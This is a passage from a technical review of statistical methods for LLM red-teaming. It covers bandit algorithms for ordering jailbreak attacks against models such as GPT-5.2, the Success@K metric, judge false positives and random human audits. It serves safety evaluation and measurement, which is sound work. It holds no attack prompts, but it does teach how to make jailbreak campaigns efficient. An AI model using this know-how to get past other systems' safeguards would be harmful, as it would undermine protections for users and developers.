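On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling succeeded on 64% of requests within five attempts, compared with 19% for the random order. The random order may have been unlucky, because the researchers seem to have used a single one for all the requests. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt and 72% within three. If the researchers had drawn a new order for each request, every position would have had the same expected success rate, and three attempts could have succeeded on at most about 45% of requests. On GPT-5.2, the attack at the top of the fixed ranking succeeded on 36% of requests by itself,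 so the one random order in six that put it in the first five would have reached at least 36%.

Feedback did little for the combined policy on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where first-attempt success stayed at 47%. The policy's formula, unlike Thompson sampling, limits how far feedback can move an attack in the ranking. Even 80 successes and 20 failures add only 1.35 points, so an attack that the language model ranks tenth cannot reach the top within 100 requests.

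### The language model's unstated links

The language model's ranking can act as a set of links between attacks. The ranking prompt includes GPT-4o's description of how each attack works and when it might succeed, so an attack may rank high partly because it resembles another with a good record. However, nobody specifies which attacks are linked or how reliable the links are.

The combined policy uses these links to choose a starting order, but its feedback formula treats each attack separately. If one attack fails 20 times, it drops about three places, but the formula does not adjust closely related attacks.

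The prompt also tells the language model not to put near-duplicates at the top of the ranking. A feedback graph uses similarity to learn about several attacks from one test, whereas this rule uses it to make the early attempts differ. The researchers did not test the ranking without the rule, so its effect is unknown. The rule cannot directly explain the first-attempt gain under Backtranslation, from 12% to 31%, and the published prompt does not describe the defence. The language model probably did better because it could start with different attacks for different requests. Its fourth and fifth attempts added only 1 percentage point under Backtranslation, compared with 12 for the fixed ranking.

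The ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request on undefended GPT-5.2, while the attacks used about 2,400 under the combined policy. A cache supplied about 90% of the ranking's input tokens, which reduces the cost.

The researchers ran both learning policies with five different request orders. Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 points under Thompson sampling and by at most 2 points under the combined policy. Some of the variation under Thompson sampling may come from its random draws rather than from the order of requests. The combined policy varies less partly because the order does not affect the language model's ranking, and feedback changes that ranking by only a few places.

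### Why Success@K is a different goal from low regret

Suppose attack A succeeds on 50% of requests. B succeeds on 45%, all of them requests where A also succeeds. C succeeds on 30%, independently of A. If a team can try one attack per request, B is a much better substitute for A than C is, with a gap of 0.05 compared with 0.20. But if the team can try two, B is useless after A:

| Second attack, after A | Its own success rate | Success@2 |
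|---|---|---|
| B, only where A succeeds | 45% | 50% |
| C, independent of A | 30% | 65% |
| An attack like B but independent of A | 45% | 72.5% |
| An attack like B but successful only where A fails | 45% | 95% |

Choosing the two attacks with the highest success rates therefore loses 150 successes per 1,000 requests compared with choosing A and C.

When A fails, B would have failed too, so B is useless as a second attempt. When A succeeds, B would have succeeded 90% of the time. A team that knew about this overlap could learn almost everything about B by testing A. This trade-off depends on the attacks succeeding on the same requests. If A and B only had similar average success rates, a team could still use one to estimate the other, but B would also be useful as a second attempt.

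*Ranked bandits in metric spaces* (Slivkins, Radlinski and Gollapudi, 2010) proves a general version of this for web search, where a user reads down a list and clicks on the first relevant result. In red-teaming terms, suppose two attacks' success rates stay within 0.10 of each other, even on only the requests where a given set of attacks has failed. If that set includes the second attack, its success rate on those requests is zero, so the first attack's rate is at most 0.10. Links this strong would let a team learn about both attacks at every position in the list, but trying one attack after the other has failed would rarely help.

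Ranked bandit algorithms target Success@K directly by using a separate learner for each position. The second learner updates only when the first attack fails. If A is first, B succeeds in 0% of the cases where A fails and C succeeds in 30%, so the second learner learns to choose C.

This approach is greedy, because each learner looks for the attack that adds most to those before it. Suppose A succeeds on requests 21–70 out of 100, E on 1–45 and F on 46–90. The greedy approach chooses A first, because it succeeds on the most requests, and then E or F. Either pair covers 70 requests, although E and F together cover 90. Apart from losses during learning, this approach is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible list's success rate. The separate learners also need more data, because 30 attacks and five positions give 150 success rates to estimate. Thompson sampling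 made only about 250 attempts on GPT-5.2.

### What stopping at the first success hides

When the system stops at the first success, it scores later attacks only on requests that resisted the earlier ones. If a team tries A, B and C in that order on 1,000 requests, A might succeed on 500, B on none of the remaining 500, and C on 150 of them. The recorded success rates would be 50%, 0% and 30%, even if B would have succeeded on 45% of all 1,000 requests.

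The 0% is the right number for deciding what to try after A, but it becomes misleading if the team combines results from different positions in the order. Suppose B goes first on 100 of the requests and follows A on the other 900. B succeeds on 45 of those 100 and on none of the 450 requests where A fails, so its recorded rate is 45/550, or 8%. Both learning policies in the scheduling study combine results this way.

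*Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by assuming that outcomes are independent. Each attack then has the same success rate at every position, and the K attacks with the highest rates form the best list. Stopping early still leaves the remaining attacks unobserved. The paper calls feedback graphs the opposite setting, because there the learner observes more options than it chose, while here it observes fewer. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a version of Thompson sampling for cascading bandits that also updates only the options the user examined.

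Trying weaker options first can produce more observations. A team averages 1.5 attempts per request with A before C and 1.7 with C before A, while Success@2 is 65% either way. When Kveton and colleagues reversed the usual order in their simulations, regret fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. With 16 options and lists of eight, it fell from 575 to 181 for one algorithm. To get the extra observations, a red team would have to make more queries and accept a lower Success@1.

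A team can also measure the bias by choosing a tenth of its requests at random and making all five attempts on them, even after a success. At an average of 2.5 attempts per request, this adds about 10% to the number of attempts.

### Finding the best attack, rare failures and overall risk

A team may want to identify the best attack before a later test and not care how many probes fail along the way. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) proves that the lower a strategy's guaranteed regret during exploration, the larger the lower bound on the expected shortfall of the attack it finally recommends. Suppose a team divides 600 probes between A1 and A2 from the running example, whose success rates are 50% and 40%. With 300 probes each, it gets 30 fewer successes on average than if it used only A1, but it picks the wrong attack only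 0.7% of the time. With 550 probes for A1 and 50 for A2, it loses only 5 successes on average but picks wrongly 9% of the time. The theorem is less useful for short campaigns, where strategies designed for low regret can also be better at finding the best attack.

*Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs* (Russo, Song and Pacchiano, 2025) derives a lower bound on the number of probes this goal requires. For the six attacks in the running example and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 630 probes without links, 300 with the two families and 265 with full information. The families reduce the bound by a factor of 2.1, much less than the factor of 5.2 for regret, because every probe of A1 still counts toward the total. The diagnostic round, which shows every attack's outcome but never succeeds, would be the ideal probe here and achieves the full-information figure of 265.

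Russo and colleagues also show that with yes-or-no outcomes, a learner cannot identify the best attack if it cannot distinguish a failure from a missing observation. An attack with successes logged in 20% of rounds may succeed 20% of the time and always be logged, or succeed 40% of the time and be logged in half the rounds, and more data does not help distinguish the two cases.

Other teams want to find as many different failures as possible. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies this goal for power grids, where engineers search for rare faults that could cause a blackout and gain nothing by finding the same fault twice. Its algorithm estimates the chance that an attack's next probe will find a new failure by dividing the number of failures seen exactly once by the number of probes. If 100 probes of an attack produced 12 such failures,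 the next probe has about a 12% chance of finding a new one. An attack that always produces the same failure is therefore useless after its first success, even though its success rate is 100%.

The greedy rule, which always chooses the source with the best chance of a new failure, is optimal only if the sources find different failures. Suppose one source always finds failure 1. A second finds failure 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of each, and a third finds failure 1 or 3 with the same chances. With two probes, the greedy rule uses the first source and then either of the others, and finds 1.40 different failures on average. Using the second and third sources instead finds 1.44.

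An estimate of overall risk needs a stated set of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate for a particular distribution of attacks. A learner changes that distribution as it uses earlier results to choose attacks. In the running example, random choice succeeds 30% of the time and a good learner approaches 50% against the same target, so a team should not read the gap between the two rates as a difference in safety.

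The average can also hide large differences between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a Beta distribution to the success rates of individual requests from a few attempts on each, then predicts the success rate with many attempts. If every request had a 10% success rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost always succeed. If the rates followed a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, the average would still be 10%, but 100 attempts would produce at least one success on only 41% of requests.

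*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the rate of very rare harmful outputs. It samples from a modified, less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Direct sampling would need about ten million responses to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10%.

Finding no failures is evidence of safety only if the test would probably have found any that existed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends testing the same procedure on a model known to have the harmful capability. If a procedure gets a positive result from 90% of models with the capability and 10% of those without it, a negative result is nine times as likely from a model without the capability. If both rates are 90%, a negative result provides no evidence.

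### When success rates change

A developer may patch the target during a campaign. The defence experiments show how policies perform with a history from before such a change. Because the defence was in place for every request, they do not show how quickly a policy would detect a change partway through.

A long record can make a learner slow to notice that an attack has become less effective. Suppose A1 has succeeded in 250 of 500 probes when a patch cuts its success rate to 10%. A learner that follows the averages needs another 167 probes of A1 before its estimate falls below A2's 0.40, and loses about 50 successes compared with probing A2. If it reduced the weight of old observations by 1% after each probe, it would need 29 probes and lose about 9 successes. But each estimate would rest on roughly the last 100 probes at most, so the learner would have to keep retesting attacks even if nothing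 changed.

Links could help if a patch weakens a whole family, since side observations from A1 would also show A2 getting worse. A patch can also break a link by stopping attack A but not B. B then becomes the best of the three attacks, with a success rate of 45%. A team that had always tried B after A would have recorded only failures for B, and might already have dropped it.

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) raised average success from 55.9% to 72.4%, with the same 120 attempts per request, by letting the attacker keep learning from its attempts. A trial of one or five attempts could therefore underestimate such an attacker.

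The library can also grow, as in the system of Zhou and colleagues, which adds attacks from new research papers after testing them on a small set of requests. A new attack has no record against the current target. If Thompson sampling starts with a uniform prior over the attack's success rate, the estimated mean is 0.50. Against a target where the best attack succeeds 14% of the time, the estimate stays above that rate until the new attack has failed six times in a row. Starting from the record of a similar attack could save some of those probes.

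## Yes-or-no outcomes, shared difficulty and judge errors

Wu and colleagues' Gaussian bounds require the learner to know the variance in advance. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its yes-or-no score has variance p(1 − p), so a team that knows the variance nearly knows the success rate. The variance of 1/4 used so far works well for attacks that often succeed but badly for attacks that rarely do.

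### Information in a yes-or-no outcome

For yes-or-no outcomes, each probe of an attack with success rate p adds

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the KL divergence from an environment where its rate is q, which has to reach about ln T. Suppose the best attack on a well-defended model succeeds 5% of the time and another succeeds 1% of the time. Then d(0.01, 0.05) is 0.01 × ln 0.2 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.025. The last column divides ln 1,000 by the information per probe.

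| Noise model | Information per probe | Probes needed at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 0.0247 | 279 |
| Gaussian, variance 1/4 | 0.0032 | 2,159 |
| Gaussian, variance 0.0099 | 0.0808 | 85 |

Assuming a variance of 1/4 gives nearly eight times as many probes as needed. Using the attack's true variance, 0.0099, gives too few by a factor of 3.3, because the variance would be 0.0475 if the success rate were 5%.

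For the six attacks in the running example, the exact formula lowers the bound only slightly, from 12.9 ln T to 12.5 ln T without links and from 2.5 ln T to 2.4 ln T with the two families.

### Results that hold for bounded payoffs

Algorithms such as UCB-N and the elimination algorithm of Wu and colleagues need only a limit on how often an observed average is far from the true mean. For independent payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit as for Gaussian payoffs with variance 1/4. The algorithms' guarantees therefore still hold with σ = 1/2, as do the √(αT) and T^(2/3) rates.

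The constants in the Gaussian instance-dependent lower bounds do not carry over to yes-or-no outcomes. By Pinsker's inequality, d(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)², which is the information from a Gaussian observation with variance 1/4. A yes-or-no probe is at least as informative as that observation, so a good learner can lose fewer successes than the Gaussian lower bound.

Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, use this extra information. Instead of adding the common UCB bonus to the average, their rule sets an attack's upper limit at the highest rate q for which n × d(average, q) is at most ln t. If an attack has succeeded once in 100 probes and the campaign has reached 1,000 probes, its upper limit is 0.098, compared with 0.38 under the common bonus. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) notes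 that UCB is the special case with the Gaussian divergence.

Garivier and Cappé simulated a problem much like a resistant target. The best of ten arms succeeded 10% of the time, and the other nine succeeded 5%, 2% or 1% of the time, with three arms at each rate. KL-UCB's guaranteed upper bound on regret grows as 17.4 ln T here, compared with 65.4 ln T for a well-tuned UCB. Over 50,000 simulated runs, KL-UCB's average regret was about equal to the lower bound and well below UCB's. Garivier and Cappé also warn that averages hide rare but very bad runs, in which the best arm has bad luck early and the learner neglects it for a long time. A red team usually runs only one campaign, so it could lose far more than the average.

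KL-UCB's guarantee also covers graded scores between 0 and 1, because yes-or-no outcomes vary the most of any such scores with the same mean. A team could use the same limit in UCB-N by counting side observations in n.

### Attacks that fail on the same requests

The assumption that observations from one probe are independent fails when some requests are harder than others. Let X and Y be the outcomes of two attacks on the same request, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

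Var(X − Y) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The variance would be 2σ² on separate requests, so a team that compares two attacks on the same requests needs 1 − ρ times as many probes. The table shows how many probes the team needs to rank A1 above A2 with a 5% chance of error when the gap is 0.10 and σ² is 1/4.

| Correlation | Requests | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 176 | 352 |
| 0 | 135 | 270 |
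| 0.5 | 68 | 136 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 54 |

The correlation is negative when two attacks tend to succeed on different requests. Such pairs are valuable for Success@K, but a team should compare them on separate requests.

A bandit learner usually has many more results for the leading attack, A1, than for a challenger, A2. If the team knows A1's success rate almost exactly, n probes of A2 on new requests give a comparison with variance σ²/n. Running both attacks on the same requests and taking the difference improves on this only if ρ is above 0.5. The team can do better by running both attacks but subtracting from A2's average only ρ times the difference between A1's success rate on those requests and its usual rate. This reduces the variance to σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. With ρ = 0.5, the team needs a quarter fewer probes of A2, and the extra probes of A1 add no regret.

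*Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (2023) proves lower bounds for a learner that can query several arms at once. Such a learner can need fewer samples as the covariance between arms rises. The gain is limited in the two-family example. Positive correlation makes it easier to separate A1 from A2, which share a family. With ρ = 0.5, the greedy learner that uses only family A would see A2's average ahead in about 12 rounds instead of 25. But the bound of 2.5 ln T comes from comparing B1 with A1, and no probe reveals both. The learner also cannot use the outcomes of B2 and B3 to judge how hard a request was, because it does not know their success rates.

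### Running the same attack again

Comparing attacks on the same requests removes differences between requests but not the randomness in the target's responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation from the choice of questions *data noise* and the variation between answers to the same question *prediction noise*. Across millions of predictions on many benchmarks, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons.

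For example, suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time on half of the requests and 20% of the time on the rest. Its outcomes have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from differences between requests and 0.16 from randomness in the responses. Even another attack with the same success rate on every request would have a correlation of only 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 with it. Running each attack four times per request and averaging the results would cut the 0.16 to 0.04, but take four times as many queries. A team with plenty of requests would learn at least as much by using those extra queries on new requests.

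*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often repeated sampling changes a verdict, using 876 harmful requests on four open-weight models, with 20 responses to each request at four levels of randomness. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at the highest randomness setting. Even with greedy decoding, the judge alone caused at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes. These were plain requests, which the models mostly refused. Labels changed more on requests with higher compliance, so outcomes probably vary more for attacks that succeed about half the time.

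Success from repeated tries can also be mistaken for a better attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports an experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, 49 decoding settings and 49 responses per setting. The success rate of single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

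In another test, the researchers sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. A team that measures Success@K for a library should therefore also measure the success rate of repeating a plain request K times.

### The recorded success rate

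A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If an attack's true success rate is p, the expected recorded rate is

sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, an attack with a true success rate of p has a measured success rate of 0.05 + 0.85p. The measured gap between any two attacks is then 0.85 times the true gap, so for attacks that succeed about half the time, a learner needs 1/0.85² ≈ 1.38 times as many probes to tell them apart.

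Rare successes are much harder to detect. True rates of 1% and 5% become recorded rates of 5.85% and 9.25%. The information per probe falls from 0.0247 to 0.0078, so the learner needs 3.2 times as many probes, about 880 instead of 279 at T = 1,000. At a true rate of 1%, the judge correctly flags 0.9% of responses as successes and wrongly flags another 4.95%, so 85% of the recorded successes are false.

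False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to one request will produce at least one recorded success 92% of the time.

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, prove that this loss of information is unavoidable and give algorithms that approach the resulting lower bound. Their version of Thompson sampling draws a recorded rate for each attack, converts it into a true rate, and picks the attack with the highest true rate. The error rates may differ between attacks, but the algorithms require them as input.

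### A ranking that more probes cannot correct

Suppose that A2 often produces responses that sound harmful but are useless, and that the judge's false positive rate on them is 25%. For A1, it is still 5%. A1's recorded rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.475, while A2's is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.51. More probes only make the learner more confident that A2 is better:

| Probes of each attack | Chance that A2 looks better |
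|---|---|
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

Once the learner settles on A2, it loses 100 true successes per 1,000 probes. Against a resistant target, even a small difference between false positive rates can reverse the ranking. An attack with a true rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 6% has a higher recorded rate than one with a true rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 2%.

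Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that no method can solve this problem with judge scores alone if the errors may differ between options. In the example, the same recorded rate of 0.51 could also come from a true rate of 0.54 and a false positive rate of 5%, which would make A2 the best attack.

A learner makes the effect of judge errors worse by favoring attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful. Suppose all six attacks have a true success rate of 1%, and the judge's false positive rate is 15% for one of them and 5% for the rest. Choosing at random gives a recorded success rate of 7.5%. A learner that settles on the attack with the 15% rate raises this to about 16% without producing any more real successes. Side observations do not help if they come from the same judge.

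### How accurate the judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses and 95.2% of 330 others, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Another judge agreed with the labels on 85.5% of the second set, but 35% of the responses it flagged as successful attacks were failures. Each dataset came from a paper that also proposed one of the judges, which could favour that judge.

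*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower judge accuracy, based on 6,642 human labels of responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% on another's. In Mu's first dataset, the same classifier was right 88.3% of the time.

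The choice of responses explains much of this difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals. Its figures describe how well judges handle difficult cases rather than all responses. But a learner that keeps choosing the attacks with the highest scores will produce many such cases.

The same researchers found that judge errors can change which attack looks best. On one model, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest recorded success rate. When they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest. Human ratings of harmfulness also did not rise consistently as attacks optimised their prompts.

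Error rates also differ between targets and subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a panel of three automated judges with human labels on 600 responses from four models and found 89.0% agreement. The panel's false positive rate was 4.6% for one model and below 3.0% for the others. It missed 33% of true successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so it would undervalue an attack that works mainly on biology requests.

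Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two targets that each have a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The recorded rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes more false positives on the first target and misses more successes on the second.

People also disagree about what counts as success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that many take their criteria from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating what those criteria are. The researchers ran eight judges on the same outputs from two models. In one comparison, the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

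### Corrected rates

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (recorded rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

A recorded rate of 9.25% then becomes (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the error rates from human labels and widen the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in those estimates. They use a small pilot sample to decide how many harmful and harmless responses people should label.

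The correction is least precise when successes are rare. With 200 labelled harmless responses, an estimated false positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which adds about 1.8 points of error to the corrected rate. That error is larger than a true success rate of 1%, and more probes would not reduce it. Reducing it to half a point would take about 2,600 labelled harmless responses.

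When the judge has the same error rates on two attacks, the false positive rate cancels out of the difference between them, and the team can still rank them correctly. If the error rates differ, the team needs separate labels for each attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for several systems can reverse the sign of a comparison and still give high apparent confidence. In the earlier example, correcting A2 with A1's error rates gives 0.54, so A2 still looks better.

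### Random human audits

A team can avoid estimating error rates by having people check a random sample of responses for each attack. The method of Ao and colleagues starts from the judge's average and adds the human score minus the judge score for each audited response, divided by the probability of an audit. Suppose the judge flags 510 of 1,000 responses to A2, and each response has a 10% chance of an audit. In about 100 audits, a person would typically reject 15 flagged responses and find 4 successes that the judge missed. The difference is 4 − 15 = −11, and dividing it by 0.10 gives −110. The corrected count is therefore 510 − 110 = 400, which matches the true number.

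With 1,000 probes and about 100 audits of each attack, the team would rank A1 first about 97% of the time, compared with only 6% using the judge alone. But the judge adds little to the estimate for A2, where it lowers the standard error from 4.9 points with the 100 human labels alone to 4.4. A better judge saves more human work, as with A1, where the standard error falls from 5.0 points to 3.0.

The audits have to be random. If people check only flagged responses, they never find the successes that the judge missed, and A2's estimate falls to 0.36. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by the share of confirmed successes, which has the same limitation. A team can audit some responses more often than others, but it has to record each response's probability of being audited and keep it above zero. Ao and colleagues prove that a simple average of selectively audited responses can stay biased even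 with unlimited audits.

A simulation in another version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) used a judge biased towards the wrong option. Selecting by judge scores alone never found the best option. Adapting the audit rate to the data reduced costs by about 10% compared with a fixed rate, with the same accuracy.

Using several judges does not replace audits. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested judges that are biased, that tend to make the same mistakes, or that all fail on the same 8% of cases. The confidence intervals remained valid in all three situations because they relied on random audits. Judge quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

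Audits also take time, and a learner has to choose its next attack before the results arrive. Confirming a success takes the most checking when successes are rare. At a true success rate of 1% and with the judge's original error rates, people have to review about 6.5 flagged responses to confirm one success.
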